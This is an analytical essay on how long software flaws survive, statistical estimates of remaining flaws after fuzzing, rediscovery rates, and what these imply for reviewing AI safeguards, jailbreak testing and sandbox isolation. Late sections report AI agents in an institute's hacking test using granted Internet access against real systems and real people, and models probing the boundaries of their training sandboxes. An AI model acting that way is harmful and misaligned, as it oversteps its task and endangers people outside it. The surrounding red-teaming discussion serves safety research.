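- Li and Paxson deliberately chose the latest possible date of introduction, while Keller and colleagues chose the most likely one.
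- The projects were different, and a young project cannot contain old bugs.

Some of these differences favour the conclusion. The 438 days is a lower limit, so the true figure was higher, and Keller and colleagues point out that Li and Paxson found even longer lifetimes for ordinary bugs. The bigger problem is that the two studies cover different sets of bugs. One covers bugs that OSS-Fuzz found, often before release, and the other covers flaws that reached the public catalogue by any route. Bugs that fuzzers find easily may have short lifetimes for that reason alone. A fair test would follow the same kinds of flaw in the same projects before and after those projects joined OSS-Fuzz.

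The word "lifespan" varies in meaning. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports average lifespans of 847 to 1,473 days for different collections of software packages, but describes lifespan as the time maintainers took to resolve a vulnerability after it was reported.

### What happens after the first fuzzing session

Shirai and colleagues avoided having to date bugs by counting fuzzing sessions instead. They took 878 projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for at least a year, covering 1.12 million sessions, and calculated the share of projects in which the first session found a bug, then the second, and so on. The first session found one in 36 percent of projects and the second in 20 percent. By the 26th, the share had dropped below 5 percent, and it then stayed around 2.2 percent for more than 2,000 sessions.

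The high rate at the start means that many projects already had bugs when they joined, which agrees with the 47 percent that Keller and colleagues traced. These are important open-source projects whose developers have more reason than most to care about security, and some may already have been fuzzing privately. Still, in more than a third of the projects, a single fuzzing session found a bug that review and ordinary testing had missed.

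At one session a day, the later, lower rate of 2.2 percent still means about eight sessions a year that find a bug. Many of these bugs are newly introduced. In 94.6 percent of the projects that Keller and colleagues studied, reports became less frequent over time. When they excluded bugs older than the project's first report, the figure fell to 51.9 percent, about what one would expect with no trend. Fuzzing exhausted the supply of old bugs that the fuzz targets could reach, while developers kept adding new ones at about the same rate.

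Fuzzers also tended to find bugs when they were running different code from before. Coverage increased in 52 percent of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 21 percent of those that found none. It fell in another 28 percent of the sessions that found a bug, probably because developers had just added a lot of code. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, the fuzzers ran about the same number of lines each year while the library grew, so they tested a shrinking share of it. Ding and Le Goues saw sudden bursts of discoveries after long periods with few, so a few months without a new bug don't mean that a project has none left.

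### The OpenSSL flaw that existing fuzz targets could not reach

In September 2024, OSS-Fuzz reported CVE-2024-9143, a flaw in OpenSSL that Google thinks was probably two decades old. OpenSSL was by then one of the most closely watched libraries in the world. Google writes that the flaw "wouldn't have been discoverable with existing fuzz targets written by humans".

The flaw was in OpenSSL's code for elliptic curves, which are used in encryption. Most programs choose a standard curve, but OpenSSL also lets a program define its own by supplying numbers. For one family of curves, these numbers describe a polynomial whose constant term must not be zero. If it was zero, OpenSSL could read or write outside an array, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-9143* (2024). Few programs accept such numbers from untrusted sources, and The Hacker News (2024) gives the flaw a severity score of 4.3 out of 10.

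A language model wrote the fuzz target that exposed the flaw. Google's system gives the model information about a project, such as its function definitions and existing tests, and has it write a new fuzz target. The model then corrects errors that stop the target from compiling, runs it, fixes its obvious faults, and sorts through any crashes. The search is still ordinary fuzzing. By November 2024, these targets had reached over 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and exposed 26 vulnerabilities. The projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

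Google's statement is about the fuzz targets that existed, and a person could have written the missing target. In twenty years nobody had, or at least nobody had reported the result. New fuzz targets can also help with code that fuzzers already run, as the NSS flaw suggested. In cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, a machine-written target found a new vulnerability in a function that a human-written target already tested.

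FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, a progress report from a project that hunts for vulnerabilities, lists a similar, later case from OpenSSL, a buffer over-read that had been in the code for the old DES cipher for 25 years. It surfaced when the team repaired fuzz targets that had not been working properly. The flaw's severity was low, but until the repair, anyone who saw that OpenSSL had a fuzz target for this code could have assumed that the target worked.

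### Discovery and repair in 2026

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The rise mainly reflects more searching, since software can't have become twice as faulty in a year. Many of the newly recorded flaws must have been in released software for some time without being counted in any study of how long flaws last.

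The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. But the total number of recorded flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of those its models had found, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. OSS-Fuzz had a milder version of this problem years earlier. Of the bugs that Ding and Le Goues studied, 22 percent had no confirmed fix, and half of those had waited more than 437 days. Many were hard to reproduce, and maintainers fix such bugs far less often.

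Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that each discovery adds to the work of maintainers, who also have to look after their fuzz targets. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached patches written by CodeMender, a Google AI system, to some of its reports on memory errors in C and C++ projects. The service checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. For now, a Google engineer also reads each patch before the maintainer sees it. This care is justified because Li and Paxson found that 7 percent of security fixes did not completely remove the flaw and nearly 5 percent harmed the software in some other way.

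Fixing a flaw ends its lifetime in the code, but users may not learn about the flaw until much later. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues looked at 20,951 catalogued flaws and found that for 15.4 percent, at least a year had passed between the first trace of the problem in the project's records and its publication in the US National Vulnerability Database. They examined 94 of these cases by hand and found a median of 9 days to a patch and 619 days to public disclosure.

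## Estimating what remains after a search finds nothing

When a search stops finding flaws, someone has to decide whether to continue. A tester can use a clean run to calculate how rarely the same kind of test would fail. It is much harder to estimate how many flaws remain or how likely an attacker is to find one.

### The rule of three

Suppose each test has the same chance *p* of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. A tester who sees no failure in *n* tests can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, all *n* tests would pass less than 5 percent of the time.

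A fuzzer that runs for one day at 3,200 tests a second, about Drake's speed on Stagefright, completes 276 million tests. If it finds nothing, that puts the failure rate below about 1 in 92 million. At that failure rate, the fuzzer would hit a failure every eight hours on average.

The limit applies only to inputs that this fuzzer would generate, on this version of the program, and to failures that its oracle detects. An attacker can choose inputs in other ways. If a flaw needs one exact four-byte value and the fuzzer guesses all four bytes at random, a day of fuzzing will miss the flaw 94 percent of the time. An attacker who has read the comparison in the source code can supply the right value on the first attempt.

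Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran LibFuzzer on 25 programs that Google had collected for comparing fuzzers, each with at least one known vulnerability. In two of them, the text-layout library HarfBuzz and the colour library Little CMS, none of 20 runs of six hours each found the vulnerability. The rule of three, applied to runs instead of single tests, puts the chance that the next run would find it at no more than about 15 percent. That bound helps in planning more runs, but users are still at risk if an attacker already knows the flaw.

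The tests in a real fuzzing run aren't independent. AFL builds most of its inputs by changing earlier ones, so millions of them may differ only in bytes that the program ignores. Drake's run on Stagefright found nothing, though the code it tested very likely still contained the faulty subtitle check.

### Paths seen exactly once

A fuzzer that finds no crashes still records which paths its inputs take through the program. Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, saw that this resembles a biologist's record of the species caught in a forest. In *STADS* (2018), he treats each test as a catch and each path as a species, and uses the Good–Turing estimator to calculate how likely the next test is to show something new:

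chance of a new path ≈ paths seen exactly once / number of tests

This works because any test in the run could have come last. In that position, it would have found a new path only if no other test took the same one. The share of such tests is the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the total number of tests. If 276 million tests produced 200 paths seen exactly once, the chance that the next test finds a new path is about 1 in 1.4 million.

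In one of Böhme's examples, the estimated chance that the next test would find a new path was about 1 in 140,000 after twelve hours of fuzzing and about 1 in 1.25 million after a day. Most new paths are harmless, but if every new flaw lies on a new path, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes a new flaw. Böhme calls the chance of a later discovery the residual risk, and it never reaches zero, however long the fuzzer runs.

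After a clean run, the rule of three usually gives a smaller upper limit, because 3/*n* is less than the Good–Turing figure whenever more than three paths have appeared exactly once. But Good–Turing also works for a run that has found crashes, and it can show that a fuzzer is still discovering new behaviour, in which case stopping would be premature.

The estimator assumes that the fuzzer draws every test in the same way, which is not true of coverage-guided fuzzing. AFL mutates each saved input thousands of times, and many of the mutants follow the same path, so a path seen once is soon seen hundreds of times and drops out of the count. This lowers the estimate even if the rest of the program is as unexplored as before. The saved input may also have brought undiscovered paths within reach, which raises the true chance of a discovery. Both effects tend to make the estimate too low.

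Even an unbiased estimate would cover only some attackers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers who have no more resources than the tester, or similar resources, and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. It would not cover an attacker who reads the code, writes a new fuzz target or uses a language model.

### The cost of the next flaw

Adding computing power to the same fuzzer brings diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk studied almost three hundred open-source programs with AFL and LibFuzzer, using more than four years of processor time. They found that steady growth in the number of flaws found requires exponential growth in the number of tests. If finding one more flaw takes twice the computing power, finding two more takes four times as much and finding three more takes eight times as much.

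This happens because the fuzzer finds the easy flaws first. Böhme and Falk give the expected number of discoveries after *n* tests as

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>]

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that one test triggers flaw *i*. The table applies this formula to an imaginary program with five flaws, each ten times harder to hit than the one before, at 276 million tests a day.

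| Chance of triggering the flaw in one test | Found within 1 day | Within 10 days | Within 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 24% | 94% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 3% | 24% | 94% |
| Average number of flaws found | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Ten times the testing adds about one flaw, until the program starts to run out of them. Finding the same flaws again is easier, because a fuzzer that is ten times faster needs only a tenth of the time. Böhme and Falk calculate that 512 machines could repeat six hours of LibFuzzer's discoveries in under a minute. They divided the times in their recorded runs by 512 instead of running that many machines, and assumed the machines would share results instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

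To show what this means for defence, they imagine that Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five more. They estimate that an attacker with twice as many machines would have at most about a 15 percent chance of finding another flaw in a month, and that one with a hundred times as many would find at most five. These estimates are inconsistent. If a hundredfold increase brings five flaws, a doubling should bring 5 × log 2 / log 100, or about 0.75 flaws on average, which is closer to an even chance of finding at least one. The 15 percent seems to be the chance of finding each of the five flaws.

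The attacker would still need millions of machines, so the example is encouraging for a defender who has already fuzzed heavily. But it assumes that the attacker uses the same fuzzer setup. The pattern also has exceptions. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of AFL's coverage map in 45 minutes than 8 did. On the document library libxml2, discoveries suddenly sped up, and a three-month run showed two phases with different rates. A projection of the total from the first phase would have been too low.

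### Anderson's two searchers

Even a defender with far more resources than the attacker may miss the flaw that the attacker finds. Ross Anderson makes this argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* with two imaginary people. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian has to stop him by finding the same bug first.

In Anderson's example, a computer's software has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson writes that after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but there is only a 10 percent chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug.

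The figure for Paddy is right, since a million bugs × 1,000 hours / a billion hours is 1. The same calculation gives Brian 10,000 bugs, not 100,000, so he has only a 1 percent chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson also says that Brian will find it after ten years, but with Anderson's starting numbers the chance by then is still under 10 percent, and Brian would need about 69 years for an even chance. The correction strengthens Anderson's case, because Brian almost certainly misses Paddy's bug despite doing ten thousand times as much work.

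Real bugs aren't all equally hard to find, but Paddy still ends up with a bug that Brian doesn't know about unless hard bugs are scarce. Suppose 10,000 of the million bugs take only a million hours each to find. Brian finds practically all of these in the first year. Paddy finds about ten of them, which makes the two lists overlap much more, but also finds one of the hard bugs, which Brian probably hasn't found.

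Anderson considers three ways the defender's problem might be easier. If only 1 percent of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers but still does far less work than Brian. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a large group of bugs at once. Or the developers could make the security-critical part small enough to find every bug in it. Android's overflow checks are an example of the second approach, and Weimer's patch to Bash is close to the third, because it kept strangers' text away from the parser. Neither measure requires the defender to find the attacker's bug first.

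In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla took up Anderson's argument and doubted that finding and fixing flaws did much good in the long run. If attackers would rarely have found the flaws that defenders fix, most fixes protect nobody. The benefit of fixing flaws therefore depends on how often different people find the same one, which researchers can partly measure.

### Estimating a total from the overlap

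The overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of how many flaws exist. Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. For software, suppose one searcher finds 10 flaws and another finds 8, with 2 in common. The second searcher found 2 of the first one's 10, or 20 percent. If that is also the share of all flaws that the second searcher found, then 8 is 20 percent of the total, and the total is 40:

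*N* ≈ (10 × 8) / 2 = 40

The two have found 16 different flaws between them, so about 24 of an estimated 40 remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If they had 1 flaw in common instead of 2, the estimated total would be 80, and with 3 it would be about 27.

The method requires that the searchers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are much easier, both searchers will find those, and the large overlap will make the estimated total too low. Suppose a program has 10 easy flaws and 90 hard ones, and each searcher finds 80 percent of the easy ones and 2 percent of the hard ones. Each then finds about 10 flaws, with 6 or 7 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 15 instead of 100.

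Searchers who deliberately look in different places cause the opposite error. Their lists may hardly overlap even if they have found nearly everything, and the estimate will be too high. If the lists don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

The double discoveries of Heartbleed and of the EDK II flaw aren't enough on their own for such an estimate, because the formula requires a list of every flaw that each searcher found in the same code.

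### Measured rates of rediscovery

For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that attack a system through a flaw. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and relied on flaws that had no public fix at the time. They checked what share of the flaws other people later found and made public. The median was 0.87 percent over 90 days and 5.76 percent over a year. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40 percent.

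In capture–recapture terms, the one-year figure means that the public found about one in seventeen of these flaws each year. That probably understates how well public searching works in general. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private researchers may look for different flaws and use different techniques, and note that fuzzing often finds different flaws from manual analysis. They could count only discoveries that became public, so the study would have missed any case where another government or a criminal group found the same flaw and kept it secret.

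In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied flaws that people reported to developers. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
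| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Nearly all these flaws were of high or critical severity. The total is higher than the rates Herr and colleagues quote from earlier work, such as just under 8 percent for Microsoft's products and 4.6 percent for Chrome. It is also more than twice RAND's one-year figure, even though they could mostly count only second reports that arrived before the fix became public. People have little reason to report a flaw after that. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the second reports that arrived within a year came in the first month.

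The records are also incomplete. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta with Heartbleed, so the two double discoveries in the table don't include this well-known one. Less serious flaws may be easier to find twice. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws in its programmes and 28.1 percent of those one level below.

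Later research has not settled on a single rate of rediscovery. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which examined Chromium and Firefox, still described research on the subject as "sparse".

### When searchers share their tools

The first version of the study by Herr and colleagues overstated Chrome's rate. Herr and Schneier (2017) explain in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had counted duplicates that came from ClusterFuzz, Google's own fuzzing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They checked the records by hand and removed these cases.

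The revised figures still include cases where ClusterFuzz and an outsider found the same flaw, or where two people found it with the same fuzzer. Including them makes sense for estimating how likely an attacker is to find a flaw that somebody else already knows, because attackers can use the same fuzzers. But such cases violate the independence that capture–recapture needs. If two people run the same fuzzer with the same fuzz target and both find the same 10 flaws, the formula gives a total of 10 and suggests that none are left, no matter how many flaws the fuzz target can't reach.

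Language models have made this problem much more common. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer, as writing that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most were correct. Duplicates, which he said had never happened before, were arriving daily.

In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes the kernel's new documentation, which says that several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* reports that Torvalds concluded that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". The project now wants people to send them straight to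 the relevant maintainers instead of the private list. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has the same problem, and in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) he attributes duplicates to more than one person running the same tools.

None of these maintainers gives a rediscovery rate, but RAND's 5.76 percent a year is clearly out of date for flaws that a popular model can find. Rescorla's objection is also weaker for these flaws, since an attacker may well find them soon if nobody fixes them. The duplicates show only that many people are finding the flaws that the same tools can detect, not that the kernel is running out of flaws.

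Different models' findings seem to overlap much less. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an experiment by the security company Echo. Using the same search framework, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai searched the same versions of three widely used projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and 1 by all three.

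Capture–recapture also works with three searchers. If the projects contained about 290 issues and each model had a 16 percent chance of finding any given one, the expected counts would almost exactly match those Echo reported, and about 170 issues would remain. This estimate is rough, because fitting two numbers to three counts is a weak test of the assumptions. Any false alarms that Echo failed to remove would probably come from a single model and make the estimate too high. Issues that are hard for all three models to find would make it too low, and issues that no model could recognise would not affect the counts.

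## What this record says about human review of AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards are ordinary code that limits what the system can reach. Developers also train systems to refuse dangerous requests, and they write arguments for why a system is safe enough to train or release. People decide whether these measures are good enough, and the history of software flaws suggests an argument against relying on their approval:

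1. Experts missed simple flaws in code they could read.
2. Automated search later found many of those flaws.
3. People also approve AI safeguards largely by their own judgement.
4. Approval without an automated search is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works.

The first step is weaker than it sounds, because a single reviewer approved the code containing Heartbleed and hardly anyone had read Stagefright's MPEG-4 code. Those cases mostly show what happens when few people look. The EDK II flaw and the experiments on reviewers are better evidence for it. The second step leaves out the people who chose the code to search and prepared it for the fuzzer. The third is becoming less accurate, because some laboratories now use AI models to attack their own safeguards.

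Whether the conclusion follows depends on how often a reviewer would have objected to a faulty safeguard. Suppose half of all safeguards have a serious flaw and reviewers never reject a sound one. In the experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 21 percent of reviewers noticed the missing limit. At that rate, out of 100 safeguards, reviewers would approve all 50 sound ones and 39 or 40 of the 50 faulty ones.

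| Chance of detecting a flaw | Share of approved safeguards that are faulty |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 21% (missing limit) | 44% |
| 65% (SQL injection) | 26% |
| 95% | 5% |

Approval at the 21 percent rate hardly changes the odds. The same calculation applies to machines. A fuzzer that detects only crashes has almost no chance of finding a missing permission check, so near 50 percent of the safeguards that pass it would still have that flaw. The value of a review by a person or a machine depends on whether the method would have caught the flaw. The two middle rates come from people reading short pieces of Java, and no comparable experiment seems to exist for people who review AI safeguards.

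### Published arguments for and against

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) surveys methods for red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it, and reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends relying "primarily on automated, tool-driven testing" and keeping human experts for the most complex or novel attacks.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement rather than replace it, partly because the field has no standard definition of success. It also warns that careless automation could limit people's chances to build expertise. The first objection is stronger, because somebody has to define what counts as a failure for an automated tool, and if the definition is poor, the tool will repeat the mistake thousands of times.

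A related dispute is about what happens after somebody finds a flaw. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that AI needs the reporting system that computer security built decades ago. They write that researchers consistently find jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) and that companies can usually fix the ones they know about, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them. *From bugs to bypasses*, by the British government's AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far the methods of computer security can help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, both bodies think that paying people to report bypasses could be useful, as it has been for ordinary software.

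*Position* (2024), however, argues that adapting existing reporting processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". One unsolved problem is who is responsible for a vulnerability. OpenSSL was clearly responsible for a missing length check in its own code, but if a shop builds a chatbot on another company's model and the chatbot misbehaves, the cause may lie in the model, in the shop's instructions or in the combination.

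A company may have no known flaws simply because outsiders had no easy way to report them, so a clean record is weaker evidence when reporting is difficult. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent, or about 95, offered no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

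### Permissions, isolation and filters

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists four kinds of protection: training the model to behave well, running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment), blocking dangerous uses, and monitoring. The sandbox and much of the system for blocking and monitoring are ordinary software, so they can have the same kinds of flaws as other programs. For example, isolation often depends on virtual machines, and flaws in QEMU, a program that runs them, have typically lasted for years.

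The software record is directly relevant to AI safeguards, though it favours fuzzing less than one might expect. Many of the likely mistakes in these safeguards are missing or overly generous permissions, which cause no crash for fuzzing to detect and which reviewers often miss too.

Tests of isolation can avoid this problem by using a better sign of failure. If an AI agent that is supposed to have no Internet access reaches the Internet, the isolation has failed, whether or not any program crashed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes such a test. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the boundaries that contain models during training, and they found gaps. This is probably the closest match to the software cases, because automated search exposed weaknesses in boundaries that professionals had built.

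Another test pointed the same way, though on a simulated company network rather than an AI safeguard. The AI Security Institute built the network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier networks and without deliberately planting a way in. Two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, and an older one never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The newest model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

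The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the newest model a head start, so the result overstates how well it would do against a real company. The error is a small example of people overlooking a mistake in a system they had built for security testing.

In August 2026 the institute reported a failure that inspecting the code would probably not have prevented. It had given AI agents Internet access during a hacking test so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents used that access against real systems and took sustained action against real people. The mistake was expecting the agents to stay within their task. Nothing in the institute's account suggests that the access controls malfunctioned.

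The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on Internet access, monitoring during each run, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. OpenAI's new training environments go further and work offline. Working offline removes a dangerous route, as Weimer's change to Bash did, so nobody has to judge every possible use of it. This protection depends on the isolation working, so OpenAI tested it.

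### Trained behaviour and classifiers

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, separate models that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Training produces both the refusals and the classifiers by adjusting a great many numerical settings. A reviewer can read the training instructions and the test results, but no line of source code specifies which requests the model will refuse.

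According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, vulnerabilities in machine learning models are often harder to identify precisely because data shapes the models instead of a programmer's logic. They can still be easy to exploit. The first step of the inference from software review to AI safeguards therefore doesn't hold, because reviewers haven't overlooked a flaw in code they could read. But a reviewer who can't look for a missing check has even less basis for approving the safeguard.

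Automated search also loses some of its advantages on language models. AFL makes progress by keeping inputs that take a program down a new branch, but the program that runs a language model follows much the same branches for harmless and harmful requests. A dangerous answer doesn't cause a crash either, so somebody has to judge the answer or build a tool to judge it. The AI Security Institute also warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate the real risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a beginner to use.

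Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If a model gives a forbidden answer to a request once in 100 attempts on average, a tester who tries it once will miss the problem 99 percent of the time. An attacker who repeats it 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting the forbidden answer at least once.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attacks from a public test with 30 practice challenges, in which users tried to make protected language models reveal information or break their rules. Only 1.97 percent of the attacks succeeded, but users eventually succeeded at 48.8 percent of the challenges they tried. An evaluator who made 20 attempts at the average success rate would see no success about two times in three, and might conclude that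 the protection was sound. This estimate is rough because the attempts were not independent and the challenges varied widely in difficulty.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes vulnerabilities that the institute found in the safeguards of every system it tested. In two models released six months apart, its experts looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biology. Finding one in the first model took 10 minutes of expert effort, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

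A fortyfold increase in effort is real progress, but the figure comes from two models and covers the most heavily defended subject. The institute found that protection against other harmful requests was often much weaker, even within the same model. Systems whose weights anyone can download are especially hard to protect, since users can remove the trained refusals and the developer can't repair copies people already have.

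More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute thinks a safeguard's strength depends mostly on the effort and money the developer puts into it. A reviewer therefore can't infer much about a model's safeguards from its general capability.

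Later testing also found large differences between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a test of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under 300 dollars each. All four companies had judged their models ready for release, so release alone is weak evidence that a model's safeguards are strong. The two good results are more informative because the same test exposed weaknesses in the other models, but they apply only to attackers with similar methods and budgets.

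### Whether people or automation find more

Mulla and colleagues compared people with automation. Users who attacked manually solved 47.6 percent of the challenges they attempted, while those who used at least some automation solved 69.5 percent. With no manual sessions, the automated figure was 76.9 percent. On some tasks that required creative reasoning, the people who succeeded were still about five times as fast as automation.

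This is weaker evidence for automation than it appears from the percentages. The users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program were probably more skilled or determined. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who quickly gave up lowered the manual rate. Mulla and colleagues also work for Dreadnode, the AI security company that runs the challenges.

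The comparison also measures how often attackers reach a goal set in advance, so it can't show who is better at noticing kinds of weakness nobody has thought of. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual red teaming as still "critical for surfacing new attack vectors", and cites Anthropic's view that it can come before automated, quantitative tests. Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed in much the same order, starting with a person's idea and then using a fuzzer.

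Britain's AI Security Institute has had success with both approaches. It reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that an exercise testing AI agents with the company Gray Swan identified 62,000. The two counts are not comparable, because the larger one probably includes many variations on the same weaknesses. In February 2026 the institute also announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. Although people had to invent the technique, it is the best official evidence that automation adds something, because experts had presumably tested those systems extensively already.

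### Written safety arguments

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, with evidence for each claim. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries is difficult.

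Automated tests can check some claims in a safety case, but people have to judge whether the claims together support the conclusion. Two events in 2026 provide conflicting evidence about how well experts judge long technical arguments.

HAWK was a proposed standard for digital signatures, meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its developers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). The US standards agency NIST had kept it under consideration through two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

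HAWK's security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry, a transformation that maps the grid onto itself, but they had not determined whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one copy of Claude dismissed the idea too early and another found a way to use it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work of recovering a key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>.

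Larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the intended security but removed much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the team confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it.

The HAWK case is good evidence that specialists can identify a promising line of attack and still leave it unexplored. It is also an example of review working, because NIST runs the process to expose weak candidates before anyone depends on them. HAWK was not in use, and the same kind of scrutiny had already eliminated other schemes.

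In Anthropic's other result, an automated search stopped too early because the model assumed, as a human reviewer might, that earlier experts had been thorough. The company asked the model to improve the best attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The first runs ended with messages that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. After more prompting, the model found an attack that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical. If Anthropic had accepted the first answer, the search would have been very weak evidence that no better attack existed.

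Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it on a computer and seeing whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, compared with the week the model had spent on it. Objections that a model raises to a safety case would often be impossible to test by running them too, and an expert would have to spend time checking each one.

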